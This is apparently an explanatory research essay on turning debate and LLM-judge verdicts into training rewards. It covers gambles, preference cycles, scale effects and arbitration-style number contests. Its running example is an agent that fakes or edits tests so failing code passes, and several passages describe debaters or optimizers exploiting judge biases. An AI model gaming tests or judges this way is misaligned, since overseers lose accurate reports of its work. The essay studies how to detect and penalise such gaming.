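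The choice of endpoints also matters. If C were a disaster, such as deleting a company's only backups, fixing the bug and reporting failure might have utilities of 1 and 0.9999, and the trainer would need a very long search to tell them apart. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* handles a similar problem in gambles that involve death by setting death at 0 and the next-worst state at 1 for the estimation, then rescaling the results. A trainer could similarly choose endpoints close to the behaviours of interest and connect them to the disaster separately.

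Debaters may find it easier to argue about many tasks than about one gamble. They could compare an agent that admits failure on 100 tasks with an agent that fixes 70 programs and fakes the tests on the other 30. This comparison is equivalent to the gamble only if each faked test does the same harm regardless of the others. If discovering the first faked test destroys users' trust in the agent, the other 29 may do much less harm.

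### How people answer such questions

In health research, this method is called the *standard gamble*. A person chooses between living with an illness for certain and a gamble that brings either full health or immediate death. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes it as generally considered to have the strongest theoretical basis of the choice-based methods. In practice, people's answers depend on more than how they value living with the illness.

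Lipman and colleagues tested both the standard gamble and time trade-off on 97 students, using four successive binary choices for each condition. The average weight for the mildest condition was 0.75 with the gamble and 0.665 with time trade-off. For the most severe condition, the weights were 0.518 and 0.39.

Loss aversion accounts for part of this difference. The median participant gave losses twice as much weight as gains. Suppose someone like this values living with an illness at 0.6 and treats that as the starting point. A 75% chance of gaining 0.4 then just offsets a 25% chance of losing 0.6, because the loss counts double. The person switches at 75%, so the standard calculation gives a utility of 0.75 instead of 0.6.

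Participants also tended to treat small probabilities as larger than they were and large ones as smaller. When Lipman and colleagues corrected for both tendencies, the weight that the gamble gave the mildest condition fell from 0.75 to 0.506, and the two methods no longer differed significantly. But a second correction, which assumed standard formulas for the curves, gave 0.598 and left a clear difference between the methods. The official Dutch weight for the same condition is 0.876. A trainer who used human judges would have to choose between estimates that differ this much.

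Some choices appear to violate independence directly. In one version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function can fit both choices if gambles are ranked by their average utility. Helzner notes that a large replication confirmed this kind of pattern, but that the choices alone don't show which axiom has failed. Some theorists blame completeness instead of independence.

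*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that noise can also make a test based on people's valuations point to a systematic violation of the theory, even when their departures from it are equally likely in both directions.

A trainer can check for such problems by measuring the utilities with a second method and comparing the results. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes two standard methods. One fixes the certain outcome and varies the gamble's probability, as in the search above, and the other fixes the gamble and varies the certain outcome. If the judge ranks gambles by their average utility, both methods give the same utilities.

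### Tests on AI models

AI judges may have fewer of these human habits. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble only once. Models that reasoned before answering followed the four axioms more closely than models that didn't. In further tests, a small Qwen3 reasoning model gave outcomes weights close to their stated probabilities and showed little loss aversion.

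However, the models in the continuity test were told to maximise their money, so they could calculate the correct switching point of 50%. There is no similar calculation for how bad it is to fake a test. Emotional prompts also had a strong effect. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to express fear, it refused almost every gamble. A debater who wanted a high utility for B could exploit this by describing the gamble's bad outcome vividly.

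Mazeika and colleagues used less mechanical outcomes, including political events and changes in the legal status of AI systems. They compared each model's utility for a gamble with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. This also held when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the presidency was close to the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances of winning.

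Adding gambles to a set of choices may not be enough to recover utilities. Gambles with stated probabilities make it possible in principle to identify utilities, but in Helzner's simulations they narrowed the uncertainty by less than 1% compared with the same number of ordinary choices. Helzner leaves the design of more informative gambles to future work. A binary search might do better because it concentrates on gambles close to the switching point, although these are also the hardest to judge.

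None of these tests used debate. Whitfill and Slocum also leave ratings based on lottery choices to future work.

### Choosing a method

Plain pairwise debates are enough to rank behaviours. If the trainer only wants the best of 16 behaviours, a perfect judge can find it in 15 comparisons, and the size of the gaps in quality doesn't matter.

Win rates are a convenient training reward because developers already use them. They are easiest to justify when one judge compares similar responses to the same prompt in the same debate format. They are much less reliable when the trainer has to weigh a small improvement on one prompt against a serious error on another. Reference items work better in that case if the trainer can count something, such as true claims.

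Gambles are suited to choices under risk, such as whether to release an agent that usually fixes bugs but occasionally fakes its tests. Training involves the same kind of choice, because a model behaves differently from one run to the next and its reward is averaged over those runs. In theory, this makes utilities from gambles the most suitable reward for behaviours that can't be scored by counting something, despite the problems people have with gambles.

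The trainer could also use gambles to value the references. At *p* = 0.1, valuing 15 reference behaviours on a 16-level scale would take about 160 debates. The trainer would then need about 11 ordinary pairwise debates to place each new behaviour among them. The judge would have to think about risk only in the first stage, where it would be practical to ask each question in several ways.

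## What if pairwise verdicts contradict one another?

Suppose a judge prefers fixing the bug (A) to admitting failure (B), admitting failure to editing the tests (C), and editing the tests to fixing the bug. These verdicts form a *cycle*, and no utility function can fit them. A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which would make A's utility higher than itself.

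Other contradictions can arise with only two options. In an *order flip*, the judge prefers A when A comes first in the prompt and B when B comes first. A judge who also scores each option separately may give B the higher score and still pick A when comparing the two directly.

If the judge may declare a tie, A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. This is impossible if a tie means that two options are exactly equal, but it is normal for a judge who can't see small differences. Suppose reports A, B and C have 64, 62 and 60 true claims, and the judge notices only gaps of three or more. A then ties with B, and B with C, but A beats C. A utility function fits these verdicts if a tie means "too close to call".

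### How often AI judges contradict themselves

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested AI judges on answers to questions from two benchmarks. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of answers in both orders. If the verdict flipped when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. The *conflict ratio* is the share of pairs on which the scores and the comparison disagree. A pair with equal scores counts as a conflict if the comparison has a winner, so some conflicts arise only because the scale has five levels. The transitivity measure is the share of sets of four or five answers that contain a contradictory triple, including triples whose contradiction involves ties.

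The proposed fix uses the judge's probabilities instead of only its top answer. For scores, it takes the probability-weighted average on a 100-point scale. For comparisons, it adds up the probabilities from both orders. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the usual method records a tie. The fix picks A because the totals are 130 for A and 70 for B. The table shows the percentages before and after the fix.

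| Judge | Conflict ratio | Sets of four with a contradiction | Sets of five with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 32.4 → 8.1 | 54.7 → 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 20.3 → 3.8 | 37.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 7.2 → 1.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 11.7 → 2.8 | 24.3 → 6.0 |

Most of the contradictory triples involved ties, so a method that breaks ties was bound to remove many of the contradictions. The verdicts also matched the reference order more often, rising from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest judge. But this comparison counts every tie as wrong, so breaking ties at random would also have raised the match rate.

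*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test called SAGE, run on 13 judges with 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, while in the hard version a single model wrote all six. Each judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave mismatched verdicts in the two orders on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat the figures were 14% and 44%.

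SAGE also measures the distance from a consistent order, which is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking. On the hard version, this was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Every mismatched pair requires at least one change, so mismatches account for at least 3.75 and 6.5 of these changes, respectively (a new calculation from the published averages). The judges' preferences therefore looked disordered mainly because they depended on the order of presentation.

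Scores and comparisons disagreed even more often. GPT-5-Chat's separate scores gave the same winner as its comparisons on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones. Without ties, unrelated scores would match about half the time, so many of the mismatches are probably ties. Human annotators were inconsistent on 33% of the hard pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes disagreements between annotators.

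Contradictions can also be unevenly spread, which an average doesn't show. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. Eight summaries form 56 triples. For coherence, one of four criteria, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the triples were cycles, depending on the judge. Across all the criteria, between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 17 of an article's 56 triples were cycles, compared with an average of 14 if coin tosses had decided each comparison.

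Part of this contrast follows from the averages alone. If cycles fell on articles at random, Llama's average of 0.8% would put at least one cycle in about 36% of articles, close to the 33% that Gupta and Kumar found. Mistral's average of 4.1% would put at least one in about 90%, but only half of the articles had any. Mistral's cycles were therefore more concentrated than chance would predict, with about a quarter of them in a single article.

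Gupta and Kumar asked each question three times but don't describe swapping the order of the items. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, swapped the order when six judges compared school texts and student essays. When verdicts that flipped with the order were counted as ties, the share of full cycles was 0.0% for every judge. The remaining contradictions mostly involved ties. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the swap on 66% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 96% of the widest quarter. Judges' consistency on the widest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of their overall rankings, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs.

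### Does debate reduce the contradictions?

None of these judges had heard a debate between two sides, and no published experiment appears to have counted cycles in verdicts given after a debate. Feng and colleagues tested a method in which several copies of one model discuss the answers as a panel of judges. With Qwen3-4B, this raised inconsistency on the hard pairs from 39% to 65%. With the larger Qwen3-30B, it lowered inconsistency on the hard pairs from 65% to 52% but raised it on the easy ones from 18% to 26%. The panel members shared their opinions, but none was assigned to defend a particular answer, so the result may not carry over to debates.

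Debate adds a second kind of order, because one debater may speak before the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites evidence that judges favour the second speaker when the debaters take turns. The experimenters therefore had both sides write at the same time and ran each debate again with the arguments in the opposite order.

*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) found almost no such effect in debates about whether a document was relevant to a search query. Swapping which side opened changed only 22 of 676 labels, 14 in one direction and eight in the other. But the count covers only debates in which the agents reached consensus, which are likely to be the easier ones.

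Debate could even create cycles. A debater defending a clear but inaccurate report has an incentive to emphasize clarity, so the judge may give clarity more weight in that debate than in the next.

### Noise, position and shifting criteria

Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and each verdict is wrong with an independent probability *p*. A cycle appears if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or if only that verdict is right. The total probability is

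*p*(1 − *p*)² + *p*²(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)

If each verdict has a *p* = 0.1 chance of being wrong, 9% of triples are cycles and another 18% are in a consistent but wrong order. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts on each pair cuts the share of cycles to 0.8%. If the true order is A, B, C, then A and C are the furthest apart, so in practice the judge should err less on that pair. If the judge never errs on that pair, only 1% of triples are cycles, even with one verdict per pair.

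Cycles are most common among similar items. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models' answers to the same instructions. Its preferences were contradictory on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted itself on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of how similar the models were, not far below the 25% expected from coin tosses. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. Averaging would remove noise, but it would also remove stable cycles that ran in different directions on different instructions.

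Repeating a debate in the same order doesn't remove a judge's preference for whichever option comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives a test for this bias. If a judge has a fixed favourite and picks it with probability *p* each time, its verdict flips between the two orders with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above one half. A flip rate above 50% therefore suggests that the order is affecting the verdicts. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of the school-text pairs, and it chose the text shown first in essentially all of those cases. Asking in both orders cancels this bias but doubles the number of debates.

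Some cycles would survive both repetition and swapping. Suppose three reports have these marks out of ten:

| Report | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 |

Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle even when the judge reads every mark correctly. For example, a judge might compare reports on accuracy, coverage and clarity, and pick the one that wins on more criteria. If A beats B on accuracy and coverage, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on coverage and clarity, the judge will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. A panel of three people who each care about a different criterion would produce the same cycle by majority vote, although each of them has a consistent ranking.

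The cycle arises because the judge ignores the size of each difference. C beats A because its one-mark leads in coverage and clarity outweigh A's five-mark lead in accuracy. With equal, fixed weights, A would beat C by three marks and the cycle would disappear. A trainer could get this result by holding a separate debate about each mark and combining the marks with a fixed formula, but someone would have to choose the weights.

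Feng and colleagues found signs that AI judges shift their criteria. When a judge wrote down its criteria once per question and used them for every pair, its inconsistency fell by 16% and its distance from a consistent order fell by 11%. Since most of that distance comes from mismatched pairs, these drops are only weak evidence about stable cycles.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tried to distinguish real cycles from noise. They asked three small models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. In their model of noise, items are evenly spaced on a scale, and the share of triples that are cycles falls towards zero as the list gets longer. In the three models' verdicts, the share stayed roughly constant. But they made the shorter lists by sampling items at random from the longer ones, which keeps the expected share the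 same whatever causes the cycles.

The more direct test is to repeat the three debates in both orders and see whether the cycle persists. If each option beats the next 60% of the time, it takes about 100 debates per pair to put every win rate two standard errors above 50%.

### Fitting a scale anyway

The trainer can fit the scale that best matches the verdicts. If the cycles are noise, this makes good use of the data. Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores, instead of comparing each model with a single baseline. The correlation between their ranking and one based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

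The fitted scale hides a stable cycle. Each of the three reports wins once and loses once, so Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores, although their totals are 18, 17 and 15. Reversing any one of the three verdicts would restore a ranking, but there is no basis in the verdicts for choosing which one. Gupta and Kumar tested a method that finds the ranking requiring the fewest reversals. Compared with counting wins, its rankings agreed better with human rankings for one judge, worse for another and equally well for the other two.

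The fitted scores also depend on which items are in the set. If the trainer adds an exact copy of B, report A has two wins and one loss and moves to the top, although nobody has learned anything new about A.

### Discarding the contradictions

Another option is to keep only the verdicts that agree. On SAGE's hard pairs, this would discard a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons and 44% of GPT-5-Chat's. Each hard pair consists of two answers by the same model to the same question, which is what a trainer usually has to compare in reinforcement learning. The discarded pairs also tend to be the closest ones, so the judge looks more decisive in the remaining data than it is.

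Keeping only pairs with the same verdict in both orders can also magnify a bias. *Who Judges Matters* measures how much judges favour answers from their own model family, and the measured favouritism roughly tripled under this filter.

Removing whole items is more drastic. Suppose the judge ranks eight summaries perfectly except for preferring the worst to the best. That one mistake creates six three-item cycles, which together include every summary, so a trainer who discarded every item in a cycle would discard all eight.

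*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps every pair and tosses a coin when the verdict changes with the order of presentation. This favours neither side on average, but if all three pairs in a triple are settled this way, a quarter of such triples become cycles. Recording a tie instead avoids these cycles and preserves the fact that the judge gave no consistent verdict.

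### Choosing a mixture instead of a scale

If the trainer only needs to choose among the options, a scale may be unnecessary. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose choosing at random from a mixture that no rival beats more than half the time. They call it the *von Neumann winner*. If *w*(*a*) is the probability of choosing option *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the chance that *a* beats *b* minus the chance that *b* beats *a*, the mixture must satisfy

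Σₐ *w*(*a*) *P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ 0 for every option *b*

For the three reports, the solution is to choose each one a third of the time. Against A, this mixture draws when it picks A, loses when it picks B and wins when it picks C, so it comes out even, and likewise against B and C. Such a mixture always exists because it is the best strategy in a game where two players each pick an option and the judge decides who wins, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that this game has a best strategy. If one option beats all the others, the mixture consists of that option alone.

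This method still works if a copy of B is added, because the two copies can split B's third of the probability. Random errors that are equally common on every pair don't change the solution either, since they multiply every *P*(*a*, *b*) by the same factor, 1 − 2*p*. A trainer can approximate the mixture by having two copies of a learner compete, as in one of Dudík and colleagues' algorithms. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a version of the von Neumann winner as the target for training language models.

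With the mixture, the trainer no longer gets a rating, and so can't tell whether A is good enough to release or how much worse C is. The mixture can also lead to worse choices than a sound scale would. On the marks in the table, choosing each report a third of the time gives an average total of 16.7, while always choosing A gives 18.

The method also does not account for what is at stake in each comparison. In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, it would always choose the model that wins more comparisons, even though the other model corrects a dangerous error.

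## Why not have the judge or the debaters state the number?

All the methods so far compute a number from verdicts that can contradict one another. A trainer could skip that step by holding one debate about a report's quality and asking the judge for a score. Or each debater could name a number before the debate, and the judge could decide which is closer to the truth.

### One debate, then a score

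A judge who picks one of 16 scores after a single debate could in principle supply the four bits that a binary search collects over four debates.

Several AI systems already work roughly this way. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes one in which a grader scores an output, a critic attacks the output, a defender answers the critic, and the grader then revises the score.

Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, built a similar system for marking school essays. An AI model creates four evaluators to suit the essay, such as a middle-school teacher for an eighth-grade essay. Each evaluator sets its own criteria, then gives reasons and marks for three traits. The evaluators discuss the essay, and a moderator settles on one score. Jang and colleagues measured agreement with human marks on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large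 disagreements count more than small ones. Compared with asking the model for reasons and a score, the system raised agreement from 0.364 to 0.483 with GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.370 to 0.499 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. With GPT-4.1 mini, most of the gain came from using separate evaluators, which improved agreement by 20.6% without the discussion and 32.7% with it.

In this system, one model wrote the whole discussion in a single response, and no evaluator was assigned to argue for an undeserved mark. The result is evidence that several points of view help an honest scorer, but it doesn't show whether the score would stay accurate against a skilled debater trying to raise it.

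*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a design that is closer to a real debate. An advocate argues for the highest score the evidence supports, and a challenger looks for serious defects. If the judge confirms a defect, the score is capped, however good the rest of the work is. For example, a confirmed critical resource leak limits a program's robustness score to 2 out of 5. Each cap is in effect a threshold debate, because one checkable fact is enough to show that the score is below 3.

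Without such rules, debate theory offers little support for a score. A ruling on a single claim can decide a threshold debate, but the judge could not tell from it whether the report deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Narrowing the debate to one claim works only if somebody has already stated a number for the other side to attack.

### The number depends on the scale

The judge's score also depends on which numbers the trainer offers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to score the same 2,284 answers in thirteen formats that differed only in the range of permitted scores. They converted every score to a 0–100 scale and compared it with the score the same answer got on the 0–5 scale. On average across the other twelve formats, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

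The table shows five of the formats on two of the benchmarks. The last column gives the share of instruction-following scores that moved by more than 10 points.

| Range offered | Average, hard chat prompts | Average, instruction following | Scores that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 20.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 24.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 32.2% |
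| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 36.4% |

The third row uses an ordinary percentage scale, unlike the last two ranges, which nobody would choose. Switching to it from the 0–5 scale lowered the instruction-following average by only 0.7 points, although nearly a quarter of the individual scores moved by more than 10. Most of the changes cancelled out in the average. Rounding to the nearest whole mark on the 0–5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 points, so it can't explain changes of more than 10. Kim and colleagues set the judge's sampling randomness to zero, which limits ordinary noise but may not remove all of it.

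Part of the cause is that the judge favours certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That score converts to only 80 out of 100, though it looks like a high mark. When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the share of maths scores on this scale that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the hard chat prompts, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is less clear what counts as a fully correct answer to them.

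On the 0–5 scale, the judge gave the top mark 78.9% of the time. A mark with six possible values can carry up to 2.6 bits of information, but with that many fives it carries at most about 1.2. This is a new calculation, which assumes that the judge uses only whole marks. Many of the answers did deserve full marks, but a trainer who has to choose among several good answers learns little if they all get fives. In *MAGIC* (2025), AI essay scorers instead stayed close to the average, while human markers used the whole range.

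Bunching can make a judge look more accurate. In one of Wahi's experiments, an AI optimizer rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's scores for code closer to the reference scores. When the optimizer replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, the judge stopped producing usable scores, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimizer kept the change.

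Choosing a better scale helps only a little. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six AI models scored the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups' averages, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. But for answers to open-ended questions, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.570. The groups' averages differed by 11% to 12% of the scale, which would be about 11 claims on the example report. None of these judges heard a debate, which might have reduced the gap.

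Scores are more dependable for ranking whole systems. When Kim and colleagues scored eight AI models on two benchmarks in six formats, the models ranked in the same order every time. A trainer who compares averages over hundreds of outputs can therefore use scores with some confidence, as long as the scale stays the same. That confidence doesn't extend to a rule such as "release anything above 0.8", which depends on each output's exact score.

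### Ratings and yes-or-no answers can disagree

Replacing a number with threshold debates assumes that a judge who would rate a report at 0.67 says yes at every threshold up to 0.67 and no above it. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. They had five AI models act as survey respondents and respond to 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," by rating their support from 0 to 10 in one version and answering yes or no in the other. The ratings favored support 74.5% of the time, but the models said yes only 60.7% of the time, so at least 13.8% of responses changed sides with the format.

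In a second experiment, the models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive. They judged 39.9% positive when giving ratings, but 24.6% when choosing between two neutral letters. With yes-or-no answers, the share was 23.2% when "yes" meant positive and 59.3% when "no" did, so the models seemed biased towards both the negative judgement and the word "no".

The same habit would make threshold debates give lower ratings than a direct score. For the survey statements, the share of yeses fell by 13.8 points. If it fell by that much on average across all thresholds, the example report's random-threshold average would drop from 64 true claims to about 51. This is only an illustration, because Lu and colleagues tested just one dividing line, the middle of the scale. Ratings may also shift upward instead in debates, where the AI judges tested on code and logic were more likely to accept wrong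 solutions than to reject correct ones. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which Honduran households were more likely to say yes in a yes-or-no format, the opposite of what the AI models did.

For the headlines, the models' ratings showed no significant overall bias relative to human annotators, while their yes-or-no answers did. But the annotators had also used a rating scale, which favours ratings in this comparison, so the result doesn't establish that the ratings are right and the yes-or-no answers wrong.

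A trainer can cancel a preference for the word "no" by asking "do at least 66 claims hold?" in half the debates and "do fewer than 66 hold?" in the other half. A preference for the harsher judgement, which also appeared with the neutral letters, would remain. To measure it, the trainer needs reports with a known number of true claims.

### Two debaters, two numbers

In the second alternative, the debaters state the numbers. Suppose Alice says that 64 of the example report's claims hold, Bob says 78, and the reward goes to whoever is nearer the true count. The midpoint is 71, so the judge can pick the winner by deciding whether at least 71 claims hold, without knowing the exact count (a tie at 71 goes to Bob). A contest between two numbers is therefore a single threshold debate at their midpoint.

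No published work appears to analyse AI debates of this kind, so the calculations that follow are new.

With an accurate judge, the true value beats any other number a debater could name, because no other number can be nearer. Two debaters who both know that 64 claims hold should both say 64, and the trainer then doesn't need a debate. If Bob says 78 instead, the trainer needs only one debate to settle the disagreement, because the debaters have already done the searching with their own knowledge. That debate's sensitivity ρ, which sets how many times the trainer has to repeat it, is about 4.6, compared with a total of 36.6 for the four debates of a binary search.

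But that verdict shows only that fewer than 71 claims hold, not that the recorded rating is correct. Alice would also have won with 60, and the trainer would then have recorded 60. The trainer's only reason to trust the winning number is that a rival could have gained from any error in it.

This only works if both debaters commit to their numbers at the same time. If Alice hears Bob's 78 first, her safest reply is 77, because then she wins whenever fewer than 78 claims hold. The recorded rating would be 13 claims too high.

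### How close the numbers can get to the truth

Now suppose Bob says 68. The midpoint is 66, where ρ is 16. If the trainer's limit is 10, Alice can't defend her answer even though it is exactly right, and the trainer has to call the contest a draw. With that limit, her answer draws against every rival answer from 53 to 70.

Over many rounds of training, competition would do somewhat better than this. A debater who has learned that her rival tends to say 70 can say 69. The question is then whether at least 70 claims hold, ρ is only 5.3, and she wins. Her rival then has a reason to say 68, and so on towards the truth. This stops at 67, because a debater who says 66 would have to defend "fewer than 67 hold", where ρ is 10.7, above the limit of 10. If the debaters start too low, their numbers rise only to 58. Training can therefore settle on any number from 58 to 67, the same range that threshold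 searches leave open under that limit.

Confirming the winning number takes most of the work of the full search. To show that the count lies between 60 and 65, the trainer still has to hold the debates at 60 and 66, which make up about four fifths of that work. For large batches, it may be enough to confirm the numbers for a random sample of reports.

Mistakes that both debaters share are a bigger worry. Suppose six of the report's claims rest on a study that has since been retracted, and both debaters learned about the study from the same training data. Both say 70, so nobody disputes it. On a ladder, the trainer assigns someone to argue that fewer than 66 claims hold, and that debater at least has a reason to look for the retraction. The trainer could keep some of this incentive by occasionally ignoring the agreed number and holding a debate at a random threshold with assigned sides.

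The debaters will also learn to anticipate the judge's mistakes. If the judge always credits this report with six claims too many, 70 will beat the correct 64 in every debate. Both debaters will end up saying 70, and the trainer will get the number the judge already believed. A similar result holds in *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side of a dispute names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, recounts Crawford's 1979 result that if both sides know which settlement the arbitrator considers fair, the outcome is the same as when the arbitrator sets the figure. Debate has one advantage here, because the judge can rule on a single narrow claim instead of picking a point on a scale.

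### When the debaters are unsure

If the debaters don't know the true value, the contest rewards them for naming the median of their beliefs, but the trainer usually wants the average. Suppose 60 of a report's claims depend on one dataset, and both debaters think there is a 60% chance that 80 claims hold and a 40% chance that the dataset is faulty and only 20 do. The average is 56. But a debater who says 80 beats one who says 56 whenever the dataset is sound, which is 60% of the time, so both should say 80. Over many such reports, the ratings would be 24 claims too high on average. Debates at random thresholds would give the right average if the judge were accurate.

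Forecasting contests have a related problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) warns that giving the whole prize to the winner can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that the best forecaster may instead report more moderate beliefs to protect a lead, however many events the contest covers. They also found that two contestants will be roughly truthful if they are unsure enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better. This is encouraging for debate, which has two contestants, but debaters who train against each other for thousands of rounds may come to know each other's strengths too well for the result to apply.

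The contest works even less well if the debaters care about the rating itself. A trainer might reward Alice more for a higher rating and Bob more for a lower one, for instance to stop them from losing debates on purpose. If each debater names a number and the judge must pick one, the debate then becomes final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball has used for salary disputes since 1975. Stevens proposed this method in 1966 because each side asks for too much when arbitrators can split the difference. He hoped that making arbitrators choose one of the two offers would bring the offers closer together.

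Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the offers needn't meet. A more extreme offer is less likely to win but pays more if it does, so each side stops some way from the middle. For most common distributions of the arbitrator's opinion, the two offers stay at least two standard deviations apart. If the distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, Powers gives the distance of each offer from the middle as

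σ√(2π)/2 ≈ 1.25σ

If the debaters expect the judge's view of the example report to centre on 64 claims with a standard deviation of 4, Bob should say 59 and Alice 69, so the rating will be off by five claims whichever number wins. If the trainer instead rewards the debaters only for being nearer to the judge's view, neither gains by moving away from 64.

*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* describes a rule that brings the offers together. If the arbitrator's own figure falls between the two offers, the nearer offer wins. If it falls outside them, the arbitrator's figure stands, unless the offers have met or crossed. When opinions are spread symmetrically around a single peak, both sides do best by offering the median. To use this rule in a debate, the trainer would need a judge who can state a number, and that number would again depend on the scale.

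## When is one threshold debate enough?

Trainers often want a rating only to make a decision, such as whether to accept or reject a report. They then need to know only whether the value is above or below the *decision threshold*, where the best action changes from reject to accept. A single threshold debate at that point gives the answer.

The threshold depends on what sound and false claims are worth. Suppose each sound claim in an accepted report gains the user *b*, each false claim costs *c*, and a rejected report gains nothing. If a share *v* of the claims is sound, accepting gains an average of *vb* − (1 − *v*)*c* per claim. The trainer should therefore accept when

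*v* ≥ *c*/(*b* + *c*)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to score a model that may decline to answer a question. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and declining scores 0, so answering scores higher on average than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above τ.

### Hard debates with little at stake

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, the threshold is 0.75, or 72 of the example report's 96 claims. Only 64 claims hold, so accepting the report would gain 64 units from those and lose 96 from the other 32. The debate at 72 is fairly easy, with a sensitivity ρ of 4, and eleven runs are enough to catch a false answer 95% of the time. A four-step search for the report's level would take 105 runs and lead to the same decision.

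If *c* is 2 instead, the threshold is exactly 2/3, or 64 claims. ρ rises to 64, and the same reliability takes 191 runs. But accepting the report gains 64 units and loses 64, so the trainer would do just as well choosing at random.

In general, a wrong verdict loses *b* + *c* for every claim between the true count and the threshold. Halving the margin halves this loss and roughly doubles the work of preventing it, so preventing each unit of loss takes about four times as much work. (The calculations for the example report here and below are new.) *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes an investment with the same pattern of loss. An investor can pay a fixed price for a company's uncertain future revenue, and the wrong choice costs the difference between the revenue and the price.

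A judge who errs mostly in close cases therefore does less damage than the error rate suggests. Suppose the chance of a wrong verdict falls linearly from 50% at the threshold to zero at 12 claims away. The average loss is zero at the threshold, where the judge is guessing but a mistake loses nothing. With *c* = 3, the average loss peaks at 6 units when the case is six claims away, because the judge errs 25% of the time there and each mistake loses 24 units.

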